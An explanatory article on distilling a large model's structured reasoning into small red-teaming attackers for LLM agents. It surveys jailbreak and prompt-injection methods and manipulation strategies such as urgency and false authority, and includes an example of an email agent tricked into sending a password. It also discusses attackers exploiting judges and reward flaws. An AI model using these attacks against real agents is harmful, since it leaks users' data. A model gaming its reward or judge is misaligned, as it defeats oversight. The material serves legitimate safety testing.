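# Distilling a large model's structured reasoning into small red-teaming models: cost, effectiveness and generalisation

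## What is a red-teaming model, and why train a small one?

Red-teaming means attacking a system so that its developers learn of faults before an outsider exploits them. Red-teaming a language model involves writing inputs that might lead it to do something its developers have forbidden, such as insulting a user, giving out private data or deleting files. People first did this by hand, and many still do. A red-teaming model is a language model that writes these inputs.

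Human testers are inventive but expensive, and they can write only a limited number of tests. Fixed lists of test questions cost little to rerun, but they become less useful over time because developers train new models until they score well on the published lists. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) warn that good scores on such lists can give a false sense of security while new kinds of attack keep appearing. A red-teaming model can produce as many new inputs as needed and adapt them to the system under test. Padmakumar and colleagues regard it as a complement to human testers, who are better at anticipating what real users will type.

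### The attacker, the target and the judge

The red-teaming model is usually called the attacker, and the model or agent under test is the target. A judge decides whether each attack succeeded. The judge can be a small classifier, a second language model with written instructions, or a simple rule, such as a program that searches the target's reply for anything formatted like a social security number.

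In the basic sequence, used in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the attacker writes a test case, the target replies, and the judge marks the reply as harmful or not. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) added feedback. When an attack fails, the attacker receives the prompt, the reply and the score, then writes a revised attempt. This repeats until an attack succeeds or the budget of attempts runs out. The attacker has access to all its earlier failed attempts, but the target sees only the current prompt.

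The whole loop depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses harmful replies, real faults go undetected, and if it labels harmless replies as harmful, the attacker appears more successful than it is.

Most of this work assumes black-box access, where the tester can send inputs to the target and read its outputs but cannot inspect its internals. A company that builds a product on another firm's model normally has only this access. White-box methods need the internals. One well-known example searches for strings of characters that trigger forbidden behaviour in the target. Chao and colleagues allowed it about 256,000 queries per behaviour, compared with at most 90 for their own black-box loop.

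### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and agents

In a jailbreak, the user wants help that the model would normally refuse to give, and disguises the request, for example as fiction or role-play, until the model complies.

In a prompt injection, the user may be innocent, because the malicious instructions can be in material that the model reads while it works, such as a web page, a document or an email. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection. It uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where a user's own message overrides the product developer's instructions.

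Prompt injection matters most for LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) with a set of tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a file system. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives its inputs. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before it continues. An agent's trajectory is the sequence of tool calls it makes during a task.

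Suppose a user tells an agent to check the inbox and complete any required steps, and one of the emails asks for the user's social security number. If the agent sends the number, it leaks private data against the user's wishes. The leak can also start with the user, who tells the agent to send the number to someone. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft and the University of California, Santa Cruz, tests agents against both sources of risk. Unlike a chatbot, which produces bad text when it fails, an agent may already have sent the email or spent the money, and a tester has to look at the trajectory to find out.

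### How a model learns to reason, and to attack

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The attackers in the SIRAJ study range from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

A reasoning model writes out its working before it gives an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) showed that a model can learn to do this from training on results alone. The researchers gave a model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and rewarded correct answers in the required layout without constraining the content of the working. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its responses grew steadily longer, to hundreds or thousands of tokens, as it increasingly checked its steps and tried alternatives. Further training made the working more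 readable and produced DeepSeek-R1, the 671-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues later used as their teacher. Such working also appears to help an attacker. When Zhou and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, its success rate against agents running on OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 23.3 to 36.8 per cent. Against GPT-5-mini it rose less, from 20.7 to 25.9 per cent.

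Distillation transfers a skill from a large model, the teacher, to a smaller one, the student. In the original technique, the student learned to match the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. The word is now commonly used more loosely, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this looser sense as using a stronger model's outputs to train a smaller one. The teacher writes answers, with or without its reasoning, and the student learns to reproduce them. DeepSeek-AI made several smaller reasoning models from R1's outputs in this way. One known weakness is that the student trains on the teacher's text but must later continue its own. A small error puts it in a context that the training examples didn't cover, where further errors are more likely, and this has more chances to happen in a long output than in a short one.

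Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual method of distillation in this looser sense. Each training example pairs an input *s* with a desired output made up of tokens *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on. Training makes that output more likely by adjusting the student to reduce −Σ log *p*(*u*ⱼ | *s*, *u*₁ … *u*ⱼ₋₁), where *p* is the probability the student assigns to each token given the input and the tokens before it. SFT does not test whether an output works, so if the examples are attacks, someone must first select the ones that succeeded.

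Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on the results of its own outputs. A reward scores each output, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. For an attacker, the obvious reward is the judge's verdict. The attacker can then learn attacks that are not in its teacher's examples, but it can also end up repeating a single trick that works.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the form of RL that both Zhou and colleagues and Padmakumar and colleagues used to train small attackers. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a variant of an older algorithm that needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

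*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep training stable, the method limits how much any one update can gain from changing the model's probabilities, and penalises drifting from a reference copy of the model.

DeepSeek-AI used 16 attempts at each question. If 4 of them succeed and earn a reward of 1 while the other 12 earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so each of the rarer successes affects the model more than each failure does. If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Lambert reports that many teams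 therefore restrict their training problems to those that the starting model already solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. An attacker that never succeeds against a strong target falls below that range. This problem is known as a cold start, and it is one reason to train the attacker on a teacher's examples first.

### From prompted to trained attackers

The figures from 2022 to 2024 that follow are historical. Their target models are several generations old, so the success rates don't show how vulnerable today's models are.

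Perez and colleagues, then at DeepMind, attacked a 280-billion-parameter chatbot with another copy of the same underlying model. Given only a one-line prompt, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7 per cent of them drew offensive replies. Training the attacker with RL at the most aggressive setting raised the share to over 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of the questions then contained the same word. Trained attackers since then have faced the same trade-off between success and variety.

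In an appendix to the same study, a 7-billion-parameter attacker drew offensive replies 4.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the model forty times larger, which was prompted in the same way. This suggests that a small attacker may be as effective as a large one, but the evidence is limited. The comparison covered only prompted attackers, the target was easy to provoke, and the small model's questions were themselves offensive about twice as often as the larger model's, which may account for some of its success.

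In the same year, human testers were still the main source of attacks. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks. They also found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack successfully as their size increased, up to the largest they tested, which had 52 billion parameters.

Two approaches then developed side by side. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) continued with training, using RL to make GPT-2-large, a model with under a billion parameters, produce varied prompts that drew harmful text from a target. Chao and colleagues relied on instructions and repeated attempts instead of training their attacker. Their method succeeded on 88 per cent of test behaviours against Vicuna, an open model of the time, 48 per cent against GPT-4, 4 per cent against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2.

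Researchers have since trained both small and large attackers. Zhou and colleagues distilled R1's reasoning, set out under fixed headings, into Qwen3-8B. Padmakumar and colleagues, at the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained the same small model by RL, without any teacher's attacks to imitate. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. Training it took about as much computing power as the RL stage of a recent production model, and they describe it as the largest safety training run on record.

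### Reasons for wanting a small attacker

The most obvious reason to train a small model is the number of attacks that testing can require. To test 16 agents, Zhou and colleagues generated 1,920 risky tasks, called seed test cases, for an attacker to rewrite more persuasively. At up to three attempts per task, a full pass over a single target could require 5,760 attacks, though their own comparison of attackers used a sample of 384 tasks. The cost of each attack soon matters to a developer who wants to repeat the tests for each new model, set of tools or change in instructions.

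Large reasoning models are poorly suited to this workload because they use many parameters for every token and generate many tokens. Zhou and colleagues call R1's reasoning verbose and repetitive, and argue that the repetition makes its attacks worse as well as slower. If they are right, a shorter form of reasoning could improve a small model and reduce the compute it needs.

Commercial models may also refuse to write attacks, because such requests resemble those that safety training teaches them to turn down. Chao and colleagues may have seen this effect when they tried different attacker models against Vicuna. Mixtral, an open model that they list at 56 billion parameters, succeeded on 88 per cent of behaviours and the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna on 78 per cent, while GPT-3.5, which they list at 175 billion, succeeded on only 69 per cent. They suggested two possible causes, GPT-3.5's safety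 training and the greater ease of holding open models to the required output format, but did not separate them. Safety training does not necessarily rule a model out. Padmakumar and colleagues deliberately began with a safety-trained Qwen3-8B and still made it a markedly better attacker. OpenAI ran some of its experiments with an internal model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, but testers outside the large laboratories seldom have access to anything comparable.

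Finally, a small model can run on the tester's own hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a single graphics card. R1's weights are public too, but even at one byte per parameter they take up about 671 gigabytes and need a server with many cards. With a local attacker, testers can generate attacks without sending details of an unreleased product and its faults to an outside provider. The attacker also stays the same from one test to the next, whereas a model rented over the internet may change or disappear.

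A small model is useful only if it attacks well. A weak attacker is worse than an expensive one in an important respect, because its failures look just like evidence that the target is safe. Zhou and colleagues report that their student model slightly outperforms its teacher, R1, at roughly one eighty-fourth of the size. The question is whether the student loses effectiveness, by failing to break targets its teacher would have broken, or breadth, by failing with tools, goals, targets and kinds of attack that were absent from its training.

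## How is a teacher's structured reasoning turned into training for a small attacker?

Both kinds of loss depend on the student's training data. Zhou and colleagues used large models to write nearly all of that data. GPT-5 devises the agents and the risky tasks, R1 rewrites the tasks that fail, and a judge selects the rewrites that work. Qwen3-8B is trained on those rewrites before RL training.

### Generating the seed test cases

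The pipeline starts from a definition of the agent under test. This is mainly a list of its tools, written as Python functions and grouped into toolkits such as email, banking or travel. Most of the source material came from *Agent-SafetyBench* (2024), a fixed set of 2,000 safety tests for agents in 349 simulated environments. For training, Zhou and colleagues selected and refined 26 of its toolkits, containing 304 tools, and had GPT-5 combine them into 200 plausible agents, such as an assistant with both social media and travel tools. They made the 16 agents for the final tests in the same way, from 12 toolkits with 123 tools.

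Each agent is tested for four of seven kinds of harm: leaking sensitive data, losing property, spreading misinformation, causing physical harm, breaking the law or ethical norms, contributing to harmful code, and making a system unavailable. GPT-5 first rules out the kinds that the agent's tools could not cause.

GPT-5 then lists risk outcomes, which are specific things this agent could do with these tools that would amount to the harm in question. Under loss of property, one outcome might be spending a non-refundable credit that the user wanted to keep. For each outcome, GPT-5 writes several seed test cases. Each contains the user's instruction, the starting contents of the environment (the emails, files or records that the tools will return), the sequence of tool calls that would lead to the harm, and a label showing whether the danger comes from the environment or the user.

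A model tends to repeat the same few cases when it writes each one without seeing the others. The pipeline therefore shows GPT-5 the cases it has already written and requires the next one to differ from them, either in its sequence of tool calls or in whether the environment is hostile.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect by generating 30 cases, five for each of six outcomes, for every pairing of a test agent with a kind of harm. On average, the 30 cases contained 28.4 different tool-call sequences. When GPT-5 wrote 30 cases in a single step, without listing outcomes or seeing earlier cases, the average was 15.6. Listing outcomes first but still writing each case independently raised it to 18.3, so most of the improvement came from showing the model its earlier cases. Overall, the full method produced about 1.8 times as many different sequences as the single-step method, slightly less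 than the two- to two-and-a-half-fold increase in coverage that the abstract reports.

Listing risk outcomes in a separate step lets a tester ask for more of them. The default of six is no improvement on writing the cases in one step, where 30 cases covered 6.68 different outcomes on average. But the number of distinct outcomes kept growing as the researchers asked for more, up to 15, the most they tried.

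The sequence counts are also predictions, which GPT-5 made by reading the test cases. When the researchers compared predictions with the unsafe behaviour of agents running on GPT-5-mini, the agents had carried out 63.5 per cent of the predicted sequences in full and had come close on many of the others.

The pipeline produced 9,600 seed test cases for training across the 200 agents, or 48 per agent. Each test agent had 120, so the student's training material covers many agents fairly lightly.

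### The rewriting loop

The target agent first attempts the seed test case as written. GPT-4.1 then judges from the trajectory whether the agent did something unsafe. The case goes to the attacker for rewriting only if the agent refused or found a safe way to do the task.

The attacker receives the test case, a record of what the target agent did in every earlier attempt, and a list of strategies with a note of which have already been used. It may change the user's instruction, the contents of the environment, or both. The target agent attempts the new version, and the cycle repeats for up to three rewrites.

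The attacker can learn much more from a record of the agent's actions than from a verdict of failure. One agent may refuse at once, another may stop to ask the user for confirmation, and a third may complete every step except the last. Each failure needs a different revision. In a published example, an agent managing an email account opened a link in a fraudulent message but declined to hand over the user's password. It stopped at the same point after the first rewrite. After the second, which used urgency, emotional pressure, added context and false authority, it looked up the password and sent it. Across many cases, R1 attacking GPT-5-mini succeeded on 37.8 per cent of refusals when it saw only its failed rewrites and 45.6 per cent when it also saw what the agent had done.

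The list has 13 named strategies and an open category for anything else. Some strategies change the wording, for instance by adding technical terms or misspellings. Some apply pressure, add context or appeal to authority, and others present the task as fiction, role-play, education or a hypothetical.

When using them, the attacker must not change the kind of harm, the specific outcome, the tool-call sequence or the user's original intention. If the danger lies in the environment, such as a malicious web page, the page must keep its malicious purpose. Where the user would be the victim, the attacker may use fictional, role-play, educational or hypothetical framings in the environment but not in the user's instruction, since people do not normally try to trick an assistant into harming them.

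These rules are meant to preserve faithfulness, which is how well a rewritten test case still tests the risk that the seed was made for. Without them, an attacker could succeed by replacing a difficult test with an easier one. A developer would then learn that the agent has some fault, but not whether it has the one being tested.

### Four headings instead of free-form reasoning

Zhou and colleagues wrote two versions of the attacker's instructions. The ordinary version asks the model to understand the test case and the failed trajectory, choose strategies and then apply them. The structured version has the same rules and the same inputs, but also requires the model to reason under four fixed headings:

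1. what the test case is and what it is meant to trigger;
2. why the original case and any earlier rewrites failed;
3. which strategies to use now;
4. how to put those strategies into effect.

The ordinary instructions already describe much the same sequence, so the headings mainly affect how the model sets out its work. The clearest addition is a separate step in which the model must write down why earlier attempts failed before it chooses a strategy.

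In the study's example, a user wants to see a doctor between 8 and 10 in the morning without spending a non-refundable credit. The only appointment in that period requires one. The agent correctly leaves the appointment unbooked and asks the user what to do. The attacker's task is to revise the case so that the agent books the appointment anyway.

The reasoning under the four headings first describes the goal, the available appointments and what the agent did. It then attributes the failure to the user having ruled out non-refundable bookings, the fee policy being easy to understand, and the agent having an opportunity to check with the user. Next, it selects urgency, emotional pressure and less plain wording of the fee policy as strategies. Finally, it assigns each change to the instruction or to the environment, and leaves the user's stated objection in place.

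R1's raw reasoning on the same case is much less orderly. R1 checks several times whether the rules allow it to reword the fee policy, and each time concludes that they do as long as the fee stays non-refundable. Between checks, it begins to consider a strategy, and it proposes changes but drops them because they might conflict with the records the agent will see.

Some of this repetition is waste, but it concerns a real difficulty. If the attacker makes the fee policy vague enough, an agent that books the appointment may have misunderstood the terms, which is a different fault from ignoring the user's wishes. The structured version just restates the rule in one line. This is much shorter, but it leaves less room to notice when a rewrite has made the policy too vague.

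R1's training did not constrain the content of its reasoning, which helps to explain its style. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the model still reasons excessively on simpler questions. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that ordinary distillation can lead students to reproduce long and unnecessary reasoning along with the teacher's skill.

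Cutting the teacher's reasoning off partway makes the student worse, at least for agents that browse the web. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) compared students trained on different amounts of a teacher's reasoning. With the full reasoning, which averaged 1,011 characters per block, the student completed 41.5 per cent of the tasks in WebArena, a set of tests on simulated websites. With no reasoning, it completed 33.6 per cent. Cutting each block off at 500 characters gave 31.0 per cent, and at 250 characters 26.8 per cent, both worse than leaving the reasoning out. The student probably learned to break off mid-thought. A short text under four headings avoids this problem because it still covers everything from the diagnosis to the plan.

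### From R1's attacks to training examples

Even with the structured instructions, R1's reasoning departed from the required headings in more than 40 per cent of cases. But R1 also writes a summary between its reasoning and its final answer, and the summary followed the headings 98.6 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues therefore discarded the long reasoning and kept the summary. In the final version, each SFT example pairs a failed test case and its history with R1's four-part summary and the rewritten test case.

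The student therefore learns to imitate R1's account of its conclusions, without most of the exploration that led to them. This could be a disadvantage. In the web-agent experiments, a teacher with a larger reasoning budget produced a student that completed only 24.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 41.5 per cent. The researchers suspected that more of this teacher's reasoning was hidden and that the student was trained on only a condensed version. For writing attacks, however, the summaries worked slightly better than R1's full structured reasoning. Rewriting a test case may need less exploration than finding a way through a website, or the required diagnosis and plan may preserve the parts of the reasoning that matter.

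The researchers also prepared other versions of the training data for comparison. One kept R1's raw reasoning, one contained the same reasoning after GPT-5 had reorganised it under the four headings, and one contained only the rewritten test case. All had the same number of examples, so the amount of data cannot explain differences in the results.

To collect the examples, R1 attacked training agents that ran on GPT-5-mini, and the researchers kept only the successful attempts. The final SFT set has 1,950 examples. In 1,086 of them, the history contains one failed attempt, so the example shows R1's first rewrite. In the others, the history contains two (531) or three (333) failed attempts, so the example shows a rewrite that succeeded after at least one earlier rewrite had failed.

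Keeping only successful attacks does not filter out faulty reasoning. If R1 misjudged why an agent had refused but still produced a rewrite that worked, the mistaken diagnosis went into the training data. The selection also excludes any seed test case on which R1 failed three times, so the small model learns little from SFT about the agents' strongest defences.

The structured examples average 1,479 tokens, including the rewritten test case, while those with raw reasoning average 4,976. This difference affects both the cost of training and what the student learns. SFT weights every token equally, so most of the training on a long example goes into imitating R1's deliberation. The rewritten test case makes up a much larger share of a short example.

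The student, Qwen3-8B, was already a reasoning model. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained the smaller models in the family partly by distillation from larger ones, and the models can work with or without written reasoning. SFT therefore had to teach the student a particular task and a more concise way to write out its reasoning. Training took five passes through the 1,950 examples in batches of 128, or about 76 updates to the model.

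### Rewarding the student's own attacks

After SFT, Zhou and colleagues trained the student with GRPO on attacks it wrote itself, using 4,700 prompts and again with GPT-5-mini as the target. The student writes six different rewrites of each prompt, or 28,200 in one pass through the prompts. The version of the study published at EACL reports that the student's success rate had roughly doubled by the end of both stages. An earlier version, *Diverse and Efficient Red-Teaming for LLM Agents via Distilled Structured Reasoning*, gave the improvement as 75 per cent.

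The earlier SFT helps avoid a cold start, because a student that has already imitated R1's successful attacks is more likely to succeed at least once in each group.

The reward is a weighted sum of four scores:

*R* = 1.0 × *R*(success) + 0.5 × *R*(faithfulness) + 1.0 × *R*(format) + 0.5 × *R*(reasoning format)

The success score depends on whether the agent did the unsafe thing, and the faithfulness score on whether the rewrite still tests the original risk. The format score rewards output that the software can read as a test case. The reasoning-format score rewards keeping to the four headings, and is included because RL might otherwise weaken the structure learned in SFT.

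Among correctly formatted rewrites, one that is faithful to the original test and succeeds earns a total of 2.15. (The weights add up to 3, but some individual scores cannot reach 1.) One that abandons the test but succeeds earns 1.75, and a faithful one that fails earns 1.15. Failing therefore lowers the total by 1.0, compared with 0.4 for abandoning the test.

The reward therefore ranks an invalid success above a valid attempt that fails. For a tester, this ranking should be reversed, because a valid attempt that fails is slight evidence that the agent resists the risk, while an invalid success provides no evidence about the risk and may be recorded as though it did.

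The effect on training depends on the other rewrites in the group. Suppose one of the six is a faithful success, one is an invalid success and four are faithful failures. The middle columns of the table give the results under the actual reward. The last two columns give the results under a hypothetical reward that counts success only if the rewrite is faithful, so an invalid success earns 0.75.

| Rewrite | Actual reward | Advantage | Reward if success must be faithful | Advantage |
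|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful success (one) | 2.15 | +1.86 | 2.15 | +2.10 |
| Invalid success (one) | 1.75 | +0.85 | 0.75 | −1.17 |
| Faithful failure (each of four) | 1.15 | −0.68 | 1.15 | −0.23 |

Training with the actual reward makes the invalid success more likely and the honest failures less likely. The alternative reward would make the invalid success the least favoured of the three.

The problem is worse when a case is too hard for the student to solve honestly. Suppose a group contains two invalid successes and four faithful failures. Each invalid success gets an advantage of +1.41 and each failure gets −0.71, exactly as they would if the reward had no faithfulness term. This is because the group has only two reward levels, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between them. The penalty of 0.4 has an effect only when the group also contains another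 kind of outcome to compare with, such as a faithful success.

With these scores, the faithfulness weight would have to exceed 1.25, instead of 0.5, for an honest failure to earn more than an invalid success. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes validity a condition of the reward. The system attacks the safety filters of a financial company's language models, and some attacks must contain a particular piece of personal data that the filter is supposed to detect. An attack that omits or changes this data earns no credit for evading the filter. For some other objectives, the system also rejects successes that come from an unrelated failure. The researchers tested these checks on recorded and prepared examples, so it is unclear how much better an attacker trained with the checks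 would be.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward closer to SIRAJ's. It trains a single model to play both attacker and defender, and adds together terms for the outcome, the format and the faithfulness of the rewrite. An unfaithful rewrite loses points rather than just gaining none. This widens the gap in reward between faithful and unfaithful rewrites, but a large enough reward for success can still outweigh the penalty. The paper's definition of faithfulness is also looser. It requires only that a harmful request stay harmful and a harmless one harmless, so a rewrite could change one harm to another without losing points.

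One argument for SIRAJ's additive reward is that it gives the student something to learn even when every rewrite fails, because a failure that keeps to the original test still scores higher than one that abandons it. Other parts of the training also discourage large departures. The student starts from R1's examples, makes only one pass through the RL prompts and is penalised for moving away from its starting point. The ranking shows what the reward encourages, but the student may not have exploited it much. The closest available check compares predicted and actual tool calls in the trained student's successful attacks. The agents completed the planned sequence in 63.5 per cent of those attacks, but the rest are not necessarily invalid, because an agent can take a different route to the same harm.

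The success score is also weak because another language model assigns it. R1's developers found that a model in training can learn to exploit such scores, so they avoided them when training R1 on mathematics and programming. A later stage used them only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. Padmakumar and colleagues saw more reward exploitation and simpler attacks in early experiments that trained an attacker on a single goal and used an automatic detector as the judge. SIRAJ's wide range of agents and harms should make any one trick less useful, although replacing the test with an easier one could work for almost all of them.

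*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) uses different judges for training and testing, so a trick that fools only the training judge doesn't improve the final results. Zhou and colleagues appear to have used GPT-4.1 for both. GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels on 94 of the 100 trajectories they checked, which is reassuring about its general accuracy but less so about specific errors an attacker might learn to exploit.

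## How is an attacker model measured?

To calculate a success rate from a judge's verdicts, researchers must decide which test cases to count and how many attempts to allow. Studies that make different choices can report very different rates for the same attacker.

### Success among refusals and total success

Zhou and colleagues report two success rates for each attacker. The success rate among refusals is the share of initially refused or safely handled seed test cases that the attacker turned into unsafe behaviour. The total success rate covers every seed test case, including those in which the agent misbehaved without any rewriting. On a sample of 384 seed test cases against GPT-5-mini, the trained student's success rate was 49.7 per cent among refusals and 74.7 per cent in total.

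Together the two figures reveal how many cases the agent refused. If *r* is the share refused, *A* the success rate among refusals and *T* the total success rate, then

*T* = (1 − *r*) + *r* × *A*, which gives *r* = (1 − *T*) / (1 − *A*).

Here *r* is 0.253 / 0.503, or about 0.503, which is about 193 of the 384 cases. In the other 191, the agent took the unsafe action on the original test case. The student's rewriting added about 96 more, so two-thirds of the successes counted in the total rate did not need an attacker.

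An attacker that did nothing would therefore have a total success rate of almost 50 per cent on this test, and about 66 per cent against o4-mini. The total rate is useful to a developer who wants to know how often an agent fails across all the tests, but it is a poor way to compare attackers, because the cases that succeed unaided make the difference between them look much smaller. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 25.9 per cent among refusals and 62.9 per cent in total. Training nearly doubled the rate among refusals but raised the total rate by only about a fifth.

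The rate among refusals has a different weakness, which is that each target refuses a different set of cases. When Zhou and colleagues instructed the GPT-5-mini agent to put safety first, it refused about 282 of the 384 cases instead of 193. The student's success rate among refusals fell from 49.7 to 37.2 per cent, but part of the drop may be due to the roughly 89 additional cases, which could be easier or harder than the rest. This problem doesn't affect a comparison of two attackers on one target, as long as both start from the same refusals. R1 and the student probably did, since their figures imply almost the same number of refusals by GPT-5-mini.

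### Three attempts with feedback, or ten without

Most studies count a test case as a success if at least one of *K* attempts works. When the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. Some cases are easier than others, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each harmful query its own value of *p*. The success rate for the whole test is then the average of this chance over all the queries.

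The number of attempts can matter more than the method of attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published result in which one jailbreak method scored 89 per cent and another 31 per cent. The first method sampled 392 responses to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The second refined its prompt over 500 steps but sampled only one response. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three.

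They also tested simple repetition by sending 160 undisguised requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set high. At least one reply succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model with about the same number of tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only approximate, but it suggests that the jailbreak added little to what repetition alone achieved.

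Zhou and colleagues' tables have no such baseline. Some of the 193 refusals might have turned into unsafe behaviour if the researchers had run the same seed test case three more times. That would inflate the rates for both R1 and the student, so the rates themselves are more doubtful than the difference between them.

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker to write prompt injections and had it write ten for each test case. They report both ASR@10, the share of cases in which at least one of the ten worked, and ASR@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, the attacker's ASR@10 was 38 per cent and its ASR@1 was 24 per cent. If every case had the same 24 per cent chance of success per attempt, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded in 94 per cent of cases. Instead,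 all ten failed in 62 per cent of cases, and most attempts across the remaining cases succeeded. The target's weakness is therefore confined to certain cases, which neither figure shows alone.

Some of the study's tables put ASR@1 for older methods next to ASR@10 for trained attackers, so readers can easily compare the wrong figures. Against a model specially trained to resist prompt injection, the trained attacker's ASR@10 was 100 per cent and the best search method's ASR@1 was 21 per cent. The trained attacker's ASR@1 was 87 per cent, which is still a large advantage, even though the search method refined its attacks separately on each test case.

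SIRAJ's three attempts are different again, because each rewrite draws on the failures before it. R1 succeeded on 34.2 per cent of GPT-5-mini's refusals with three independent rewrites and 45.6 per cent with full feedback. The attacker, the target and the number of attempts were the same, so the 11.4-point gain comes from the feedback.

No formula converts a three-attempt success rate into a ten-attempt one. If R1's independent attempts were all equally likely to succeed, a rate of 34.2 per cent in three attempts would mean about 13 per cent per attempt and 75 per cent in ten. But if 34.2 per cent of the cases always succeeded and the others never did, the ten-attempt rate would still be 34.2 per cent. The real figure could lie anywhere between the two. With feedback, there is no fixed chance per attempt to calculate from, because the second attempt's chance of success depends on what the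 attacker learned from the first. An attacker that succeeds in 60 per cent of cases with ten independent attempts could therefore be better or worse than one that succeeds in 50 per cent with three attempts and feedback.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Zhou and colleagues compared the verdicts of their judge, GPT-4.1, with their own labels on 100 randomly chosen trajectories and found 94 per cent agreement. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88 to 97 per cent. All the trajectories came from agents running on GPT-5-mini, so the check gives no direct evidence about the judge's accuracy on GPT-5 or o4-mini. The agreement rate also doesn't separate the judge's six mistakes into failures it counted as successes and successes it missed.

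That split determines the size of the correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that also serves for imperfect medical screening tests. Let *f* be the false-positive rate, the share of failed attacks that the judge marks as successful, and *m* the false-negative rate, the share of successful attacks that it misses. If the true success rate is *t*, the judge will on average report

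*o* = (1 − *m*) × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*).

Solving for *t* gives the corrected rate:

*t* = (*o* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*).

The table applies this to three observed rates, for three judges that make different kinds of error. Each judge would agree with people 94 per cent of the time on a sample in which half the trajectories were unsafe.

| Judge's error rates | Observed 50% | Observed 30% | Observed 5% |
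|---|---|---|---|
| 2% false positives, 10% false negatives | 54.5% | 31.8% | 3.4% |
| 6% false positives, 6% false negatives | 50.0% | 27.3% | 0% (formula gives −1.1%) |
| 10% false positives, 2% false negatives | 45.5% | 22.7% | 0% (formula gives −5.7%) |

Uncertainty about the judge matters most when the observed success rate is low. At an observed rate of 50 per cent, the attacker works about half the time whichever judge is used, but at 5 per cent the same uncertainty means the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in 30. When nearly all attacks fail, a judge that mislabels even a small share of the failures can produce more false successes than real ones. A judge with a 6 per cent false-positive rate would produce a measured success rate of about 6 per cent for an attacker that never succeeded. Measurements against the best-defended targets therefore most need human checking.

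Repeated attempts make false positives more common. Zhou and colleagues checked single trajectories, but a case counts as a success if the judge approves any one of three. If the judge wrongly approves 6 per cent of failures, and its mistakes are independent, a case in which all three attempts fail has a 17 per cent chance of counting as a success. With ten failed attempts, the chance is 46 per cent. The formula therefore requires error rates for whole cases, which the published check does not include.

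*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives an example of this effect. One attack it examines makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people confirmed.

The study uses 6,642 human labels of responses from four open models. On a balanced selection of these, several widely used judges did little better than chance. One judge correctly classified 45 per cent of one model's responses to plain requests and 58 per cent of another's. These figures understate the judges' accuracy in ordinary use, because the researchers labelled only responses that a separate judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most of the clear refusals, which are easy to judge. But accuracy still varied between models and attacks,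 so a figure measured on one may not hold for another.

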